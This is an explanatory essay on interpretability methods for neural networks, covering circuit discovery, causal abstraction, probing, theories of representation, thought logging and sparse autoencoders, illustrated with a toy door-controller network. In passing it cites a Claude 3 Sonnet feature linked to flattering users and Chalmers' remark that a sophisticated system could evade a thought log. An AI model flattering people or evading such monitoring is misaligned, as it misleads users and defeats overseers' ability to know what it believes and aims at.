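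A standard test case is indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". To find the circuit, the program ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the signal along each edge with the signal from a corrupt run, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The surviving edges form the circuit. Some other methods estimate all the edges' effects at once from gradients, while others learn which edges to keep by optimisation. Researchers then check whether the circuit still performs the task when every other edge carries a corrupt signal or none.

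The size of the nodes affects what a circuit can explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for individual examples in five language models. In circuits made of whole components, the same components recurred across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example.

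An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output for one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the current version for language models in 2025. They first train transcoders, networks that reproduce what the MLP layers do using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they replace the MLP layers with the transcoders, fix the attention patterns at their original values, and add a correction for the transcoders' errors. One active feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. The graph's nodes are the active features, and its edges are these direct effects. The researchers prune the weak edges, interpret the remaining features, and check the result by intervening in the original model.

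Network 2 is simple enough to graph this way without transcoders. For a visitor with a valid badge and a wrong PIN, the badge contributes +1 to y through h1 and −1 through h2, so the total is 0. For a visitor with both credentials, h2 is inactive and drops out, leaving a single path from the badge through h1 to the open door. The correct PIN only kept h2 at zero, so it is missing from that graph, even though the door would have stayed shut without it. A graph of active parts can therefore omit a condition the decision depended on.

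The interpretability company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B connected with *The Lion King*. Yavuz reports that the model had answered a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. With 18 random neurons removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

Yavuz tried something similar on three smaller models, using two-step questions such as which country the painter of the *Mona Lisa* came from. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone (who painted it). In 26 of 32 cases, the model's answer then began with the intermediate result, such as Leonardo. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question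 also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect was disruption.

### When a network implements an algorithm

Patching shows that a part matters. To claim that the network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher also has to predict what each intervention will do. Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues use to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, makes this precise. It treats the network and the algorithm alike as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule for computing it from other variables. The proposed algorithm for the door has an inner variable B, which copies the badge input, and an output D:

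B = a, D = B AND b

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on the source and records the value of one variable, B, then runs the model on the base with B set to the recorded value. If B(s) is the value of B on source s, the result for base x is D(x; B ← B(s)). In the door example, this is what would happen to the base visitor if they had the source visitor's badge.

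To compare the network with the algorithm, one needs an alignment between them. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it, an alignment sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable Z of the algorithm, plus an optional group of leftovers. A map π_Z turns the activations of each group into a value of Z, and every value of Z must be reachable. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and τ the combined map from network states to algorithm states. The alignment also determines a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

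τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. Here L_i is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the values of all its variables. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. In practice, researchers sample pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree.

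A variable of the algorithm may correspond to several units. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network checks whether two inputs are equal by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero exactly when the inputs match, so detecting equality requires both. In trained networks, the variable may lie along directions that involve many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations. It rotates them, swaps some of the new coordinates between base and source, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

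### Swapping the badge in Network 2

The natural candidate for B in Network 2 is h1, since h1 always equals a. Suppose the source visitor has badge a′ and PIN b′. After the swap, the network computes

y = a′ − ReLU(a − b)

while the algorithm gives a′ AND b. The source's PIN has no effect on either, so the 16 pairs of inputs reduce to eight cases that each count twice.

| Base badge a | Base PIN b | h2 | Source badge a′ | y after swap | Network | Algorithm |
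|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut | shut |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **open** | **shut** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut | shut |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | open | open |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | shut | shut |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | shut | shut |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut | shut |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | open | open |

They agree in 14 of 16 pairs (87.5%). Both failures occur when the base visitor has neither credential and the source visitor has a valid badge. Someone with a valid badge and a wrong PIN should stay outside, and h2 normally ensures this. But h2 also depends on the badge, and the swap leaves it at the value computed from the old, invalid badge, so the network lets the visitor in. So although h1 tracks the badge perfectly, it doesn't fully play the badge's role in the decision.

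The 87.5% is also less impressive given that an intervention with no effect would agree with the algorithm in 12 of the 16 pairs. Swapping badges changes the correct decision only in the other four, and h1 passes all of them. A researcher who tested only those four would give h1 a perfect score and miss the flaw.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which means it detects whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. Méloux and three colleagues ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per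 circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms passed all interchange tests, under a total of 159 different alignments.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so there is some hope that they also have fewer readings.

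The evidence from language models is mixed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can still identify indirect objects when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They obtained two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges, and each got every test sentence right. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

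Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism, but their data suggest that the circuits are less independent than this implies. When they removed the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The few edges the two circuits share may therefore be essential. Three of these shared edges are enough for 87% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of the three from the full model has almost no effect, but removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%. However, Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits without these three edges when they treated the two possible word orders as separate tasks, which is evidence against an essential core.

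Makou and colleagues give evidence that different circuits may be the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found only with rare words helped just as well with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. The tests can detect a difference, as they did in small transformers that used separate components for two rules.

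The mechanisms themselves may sometimes differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit extracted from one variant of a task could work poorly on another, and proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. A single example can also have several routes to the same answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

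### Almost any algorithm, given a free enough mapping

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a simple map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible function is allowed, then under certain conditions every algorithm for a task passes every interchange test on every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the network performs the task, that the inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

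If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect recognise the base and source inputs, compute what the algorithm would output, and substitute activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The theorem does not apply to Network 2 because its hidden layer gives some different inputs the same values. When the badge is invalid, h1 and h2 are both 0 regardless of the PIN. If the source visitor has a valid badge, the algorithm requires different decisions for a base visitor with an invalid badge and a correct PIN and one with an invalid badge and a wrong PIN. Their hidden values are identical, so every possible map gets at least one of them wrong. The best score that any intervention on this layer can achieve is therefore 14 of 16.

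Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps as small reversible networks. One experiment used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn indirect object identification only after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, the model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. The algorithm could also be aligned with two smaller Pythia models that never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that performs the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results, since their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

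The powerful maps had limits. One algorithm for a simpler task stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were still too small. The learned map also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

### Restricting the mapping

One response to these results is that only simple maps should count. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly, though they see no general way to decide how much complexity to allow. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead.

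Suppose a model's internal state contains two numbers. The first is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one. The model uses only the second to choose the verb, which is plural when that number is positive. A sentence about a man has the state (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about a woman has (+1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. Replacing the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) in the man's sentence with the one from the woman's changes the state to (0, 0.5) and makes the verb plural. The swap itself created this connection between gender and the verb, though the result makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural. The paper calls this a parasite feature, and its experiments found the same effect in a real Pythia model.

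A causal test can also seem to support a plausible algorithm that the model probably does not use. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it could do so by carrying a 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. If it did, copying the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers used a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation and found a direction that produced such changes. Yet when they deleted the two-dimensional space containing it, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not normally use the direction, because other components may have compensated for the loss. The researchers had not found a carry with rotations alone, which suggests that stricter maps help in practice. But stricter maps do not rule out parasite features, which the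 paper proves can arise even with rotations under stronger assumptions.

### Asking for predictions, or for less than one answer

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the definition of implementation permissive and set a stricter standard for explanation. If a mapping gives complete control over the network, they accept that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the mapping. To explain the network's behaviour, though, the algorithm should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, someone who can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and compare the two judgements, should be able to do the same with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models handle variations of a task, such as a question about price ranges in a different currency. This requirement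 can rule out a bad explanation, as the map that failed on new names shows.

How much this test rules out depends on which new inputs the researcher tries, as in behavioural testing. An explanation of Network 3 that left out ReLU(t) would still predict every decision correctly if t were 0 on every input tried.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it supports prediction and control. Those who want more could require an account of why each excluded component makes no difference, or combine several criteria instead of relying on one score. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not yield a unique one. For circuits,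 Makou and colleagues suggest the practical compromise of repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

Accepting several explanations is easiest when they answer different questions. In Network 2, h1 and h2 together play the role of the final decision perfectly, because copying both from the source makes the door do what it would have done for the source visitor in all 16 pairs. This explanation scores higher than "h1 is the badge", but it would not help anyone repair a faulty badge reader. But when two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, a researcher can carry it out and reject at least one of them.

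## What makes an internal state about something

Interventions show that h2 in Network 2 keeps out visitors who have a valid badge but the wrong PIN. The claim that h2 stands for this mismatch goes further, because semantic content, or what a state is about, sets a standard of correctness. If h2 stands for a valid badge with a wrong PIN, its activation is an error whenever the visitor typed the right PIN. Its functional role sets no such standard, since h2 lowers y by the same amount whether the PIN is right or wrong.

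### Content, correlation and labels

Correlation has no standard of correctness either. In an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but no system uses them to represent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. Unlike a representation, information in this sense cannot be false.

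A state also correlates with many things at once. Mutual information measures how much knowing a state h reduces our uncertainty about a property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. If the four combinations of badge and PIN are equally common, h2 carries 0.81 bits about the mismatch, 0.31 about the badge, 0.31 about the PIN and 0.12 about whether the door opens. Choosing the highest figure would not settle what h2 is about, because if only thieves ever mistyped a PIN, "stolen badge" would score the same as "mismatch".

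A researcher's label for a feature is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "sycophancy". It is active when the model flatters its user. But a model could flatter people without a concept of flattery, so the label may describe a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than something the feature represents.

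### Three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. She divides a network at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into activations h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. For a given task, the activations at that layer represent a property Z if they meet three conditions:

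- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about Z for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they define it.

### What a probe can establish

A probe tests the first condition. Researchers collect activations for inputs whose value of Z they know, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If L is the probe's average loss on new inputs (its cross-entropy, in bits), then, apart from sampling error,

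I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the inputs have a property Z, its entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that predicts Z with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z. A high loss doesn't show that the information is absent, because the activations may encode it in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

The bound holds no matter how much of the computation the probe does itself. A photograph's pixels carry all its information about whether it shows a cat, but nobody would say that the pixels represent cats. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if a layer's activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

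Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such a task, so the probe has to memorise the list. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

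| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any list of tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to recover which word is present.

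In a control task, a word always has the same tag, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solver of such a task is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task rather unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, making it appear the least selective of the probes compared, but its other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. A random tag depends only on which word is present, and activations carry that information, so the control score partly reflects the activations. Low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe has exploited, as Barez and colleagues say, but it does not show that the property is missing.

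Some newer control tasks target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

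Even a good probe may find information that the network has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so knowing the tense could not help them. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When networks trained on the full data started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to 60% to 63%.

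### Testing use and error

To test the second condition, a researcher reduces the information about Z, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the output gets worse as expected. One of Harding's examples is a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has changed something other than number.

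It is hard to change only the information about a property Z, because the same activations carry information about many properties. A common method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats this until linear probes fail. Harding points out that this can destroy information about other properties, while a nonlinear probe may still recover Z. She recommends training several probes for Z, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the information. She also recommends training probes for other properties, whose predictions should stay roughly the same after the intervention.

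There is fairly good evidence that a network trained to play the board game Othello uses the information about the board that probes find in its activations. As Chalmers recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of the piece on each square from these activations. They then altered the activations so that a probe read white on a square where the piece was black, and the network chose moves better suited to a white piece. An intervention can create a connection that a network does not normally use, as parasite features show, but here the moves changed as they should if the activations represent the colours of the pieces. The altered activations were also wrong about the actual board, so the experiment shows what misrepresentation would look like.

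The third condition is meant to explain a network's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, another language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. For a simpler example, suppose the door controller's faulty keypad sends 0 for a correct PIN. With a valid badge, h2 becomes 1 and the door stays shut. Setting h2 to 0 opens the door, so h2's error accounts for the failure. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network gives the wrong label because part of it treats two different inputs as the same.

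*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Chalmers regards the possibility of error as a check on theories of content, not as something that determines content. It is still worth testing in practice whether a proposed content can be wrong, because one that can't be wrong doesn't help explain why a network makes mistakes.

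### Wolves and snow

The content of h2 is fairly easy to work out because badges and PINs vary independently. In training data, features often vary together, which makes content harder to identify. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) cites an image classifier that learned to equate snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. He compares this to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers.

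If "wolf" and "snow" apply to exactly the same photographs, no probe trained on those photographs can separate them, because their labels are identical. The mutual information is also the same. No intervention can meet Harding's standard either, because removing what the probe reads as "wolf" also removes what it reads as "snow". The remedy is to find photographs of wolves on grass and of snow without wolves. If a state responds to the snow but not to the wolf, "snow" is the better description of it. When nobody can separate two properties, Harding is willing to say that it is genuinely indeterminate which of them the state represents.

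### A forged badge

Suppose the badge reader accepts a visitor's forged badge, so that h1 = 1. This value is wrong if h1 stands for a valid badge, but right if h1 stands for a badge that the reader accepts. In the second case, the error lies in using the reader's acceptance to decide who may enter.

On teleological accounts, such cases depend on history, because a state represents what it correlated with while evolution or learning was shaping it. Suppose the network learned from records that included forgeries and marked their holders as people to keep out. Training then penalised the network for accepting forgeries, so we can say that h1's function is to track validity and that it fails when the network accepts a new forgery. But if the records contained no forgeries, "valid" and "accepted by the reader" always went together, and history cannot settle which of them h1 represents, just as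 it could not settle between wolves and snow. Supporters of these accounts also disagree about what counts as an error. According to Harding, some do not count a response as an error when the system works normally and only its environment is uncooperative.

Other accounts look at a state's present use, meaning what it causes. The door responds the same way to a valid badge and a good forgery, so use inside the network does not distinguish the two contents either. Some philosophers therefore include what happens outside the system in a state's role. A guard who relies on the door to keep out people without valid badges might then help make h1 about validity.

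The two approaches disagree most clearly about copies. Two networks could have exactly the same weights, one through training and the other because someone set them by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for their curve detectors. If present use inside the network determines content, both networks have the same contents, but if training history determines it, the handmade network has none, unless its designer's purpose can substitute for training. Present use is enough to predict outputs, because the two networks always give the same ones, but training history helps more in deciding which outputs are mistakes.

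A language model's history also complicates the question of what its states are for. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of information by appealing to a learning period, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* identifies this step as a difficulty for his account. A network's learning period at least has a clear end, when its weights stop changing. But developers first train a language model to predict text and then tune it with other objectives, and either stage might determine what a state is for. The model can also pick up a new task from examples in a prompt without changing its weights, and Harding finds it unclear whether that counts as learning in the relevant sense.

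Many philosophers now combine the two approaches, correlation and use. Chalmers observes that correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts, but it often leaves several contents possible. Nicholas Shea looks for internal states that have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation, and that interact in processes that help it perform a task. Learning and natural selection explain why such systems arise.

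### A unit whose content seems to change

Suppose that a larger controller has a unit u and an input n, which is 0 by day and 1 at night. By day, u is 1 when the PIN is wrong. At night, it is 1 when the alarm is on. A researcher who recorded only u would find no stable content. Later layers also receive n, however, and can separate the two cases:

ReLU(u − n) and ReLU(u + n − 1)

The first expression is 1 only for a wrong PIN during the day, and the second is 1 only when the alarm is on at night. The pair (u, n) has a stable content, and the researcher was wrong to treat u alone as the vehicle. More generally, as Harding points out, a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it.

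Chalmers notes that a feature researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to other bridges, so its label may be too narrow. If so, the feature should affect later layers in similar ways whichever bridge activates it. In the controller, by contrast, the effects of u depend on the time of day.

The same activations may also serve different tasks, and Harding's definition allows them to represent a property for one task but not for another. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and therefore less useful in explanations. The objection has some force, because researchers usually want to know what a state will do in an untested task.

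### Reading out beliefs and goals

Most of the contents discussed so far are single properties, such as "wolf" or "wrong PIN". Chalmers argues that safety research needs more than that. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude towards what it represents. A system might represent that banks often refuse loans to members of some group because it believes this or because it aims to bring it about. Attitudes towards something that can be true or false, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, are called propositional attitudes.

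He proposes thought logging, which means building a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The idea goes back to David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a network.

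Present methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers have edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when a prompt began with Rome and asked for a tower there, the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief. Researchers must train a standard probe separately for each proposition, on examples where they already know whether it is true. Feng and colleagues made probing more flexible by using one probe for names, one for countries and one that finds which name goes with which country. They could then read out, for instance, that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers points out that probes work for belief-like states but do not obviously extend to goals, which are the attitudes safety researchers most want to know about.

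One objection Chalmers himself raises is that if only minds have beliefs, AI systems may have none. He answers that a log can use thinner notions that do not require a mind, as when we say that a thermostat represents a temperature of 60 degrees and aims at 70. A harder problem comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. A person there could be internally identical to someone on Earth yet have thoughts about that substance instead of water. If content depends on surroundings in this way, weights and activations alone cannot determine it. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which lose little for most purposes.

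Other difficulties are practical. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would be infinite and someone has to choose what to include. Language models often give different answers when the wording of a question changes, so there may be no stable belief to record. Chalmers also concedes that a sophisticated system could evade the log.

Research on whether language models have beliefs shows how such claims can become more precise. Early studies found that probes could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one study described this as extracting the model's belief. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a belief must also drive suitable behaviour. Later researchers built better datasets and used interventions to test whether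 the states that probes detect drive such behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

### The case against looking for rules

Demichelis doubts that research of this kind can ever give a full explanation. He starts from Wittgenstein's view that people learn words through examples of their use, and that no rule settles how to apply them. Any rule would itself need an interpretation, which could only consist of more rules, and these would need interpreting in turn, without end. Definitions also have exceptions, as Diogenes showed by bringing Plato a plucked rooster after Plato defined man as a featherless biped.

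Neural networks also learn from examples, and engineers turned to them because nobody could write down the rules for recognising a cat. Demichelis concludes that it is a mistake to ask what rule a network follows when it calls one thing a cat and another a dog, because people trained it on examples rather than rules. He thinks that even a complete view of its calculations would not reveal a rule for applying the word "cat", because there isn't one.

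*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that research on the mechanisms of networks is still largely qualitative because "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization". We can write down exactly when adding two digits produces a carry, but nobody has a formula over pixels for "shows a wolf", so we cannot prove that a state is active exactly when a photograph shows a wolf. Simon and colleagues still expect a mathematical theory of training to support this research by making its assumptions precise, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in activation space.

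One reply is that researchers can test a state's content without a complete rule. To find out whether a state tracks wolves or snow, they only need photographs of wolves without snow and of snow without wolves. People can label these without defining either word, and a probe can then use the labels. This does not solve the problem of defining "wolf", since the labels still depend on human judgement, and there would be no such labels for a log of beliefs about matters that people cannot check.

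Researchers also have evidence unavailable to Quine's linguist, who can question the speaker but cannot look inside the speaker's head. Researchers can run a network again on an altered photograph, change one internal state and follow the effects through every later layer. These experiments are a way to study how the network uses its internal states, and Wittgenstein tells us to look for meaning in use. They can rule out some contents for a state, even if more than one remains possible.

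Demichelis accepts part of this. He calls interpretation a makeshift but useful solution, and thinks it would be unacceptable to give up on it while AI systems discriminate against people. He also thinks we can learn more from a system's results than from its mechanisms. That may be true of the wolf classifier, since anyone could discover its mistake by showing it an empty snowfield. But his argument about rules does not show that it is true of networks in general, because whether we learn more from outputs or internal states depends on the fault and on which inputs people think to try.

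## Which parts carry a meaning, and how descriptions of them are tested

To study a network's internal states, researchers first have to divide them into units. A poor division can make a sensible computation look incoherent, as with the unit u that stood for a wrong PIN by day and an alarm at night. The main candidates for units are single neurons, directions in activation space and the learned features of sparse autoencoders. Since October 2026, researchers have argued publicly about whether the field gave up on neurons too soon.

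### Neurons, directions and learned features

Neurons are the obvious candidate because a network already comes divided into them. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's activations would change the network's behaviour, unlike rotating the residual stream. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and an ordinary weighted sum, so it can be positive or negative. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe each separately.

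A direction can combine any number of neurons. A probe finds a direction for a property the researcher names in advance, so it won't reveal a property nobody thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions, called features, from recorded activations without being given any properties, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one represents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features for each of the 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, or 425,984 in total. Only about 100 were active at a time in each layer.

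### Three events in two neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose two neurons have to keep track of three rare events in a building: a forced door, a fire and a flat battery. Each event adds its own direction to the pair of activations h:

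d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads event i by computing ReLU(dᵢ · h), where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

| What happened | h | Forced door reading | Fire reading | Battery reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced door | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat battery | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
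| Forced door and fire | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each event is read perfectly when it happens alone. Two at once interfere with each other, and all three together look the same as a day with no events. But if each event happens independently on one day in a thousand, two or more coincide on only about three days in a million. This is why superposition works best for features that are rarely active. The drawback is that neither neuron has a simple meaning. The first is positive for a forced door and negative for the other two events.

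Polysemanticity does not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes polysemanticity as an observation about neurons and superposition as one possible cause of it. If two neurons represented only two events, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons would respond to both events. There would still be no superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and a rotation would give each event its own neuron.

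### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover directions like d₁, d₂ and d₃ from examples of h. It computes the activations z of its learned features, then rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(W₁h + c₁)

ĥ = W₂z + c₂

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average, over many recorded activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, raises the loss when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one learned feature. Researchers usually fix its length at 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making z tiny and the columns long.

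For the fire, h = (−0.5, 0.87), and we set λ to 0.1. Two features along the neurons' own axes would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87 to reconstruct h exactly, giving a penalty of 0.1 × 1.37 = 0.137. A single feature along d₂ needs an activation of 1, giving a penalty of 0.1. The penalty therefore favours the direction that stands for the fire.

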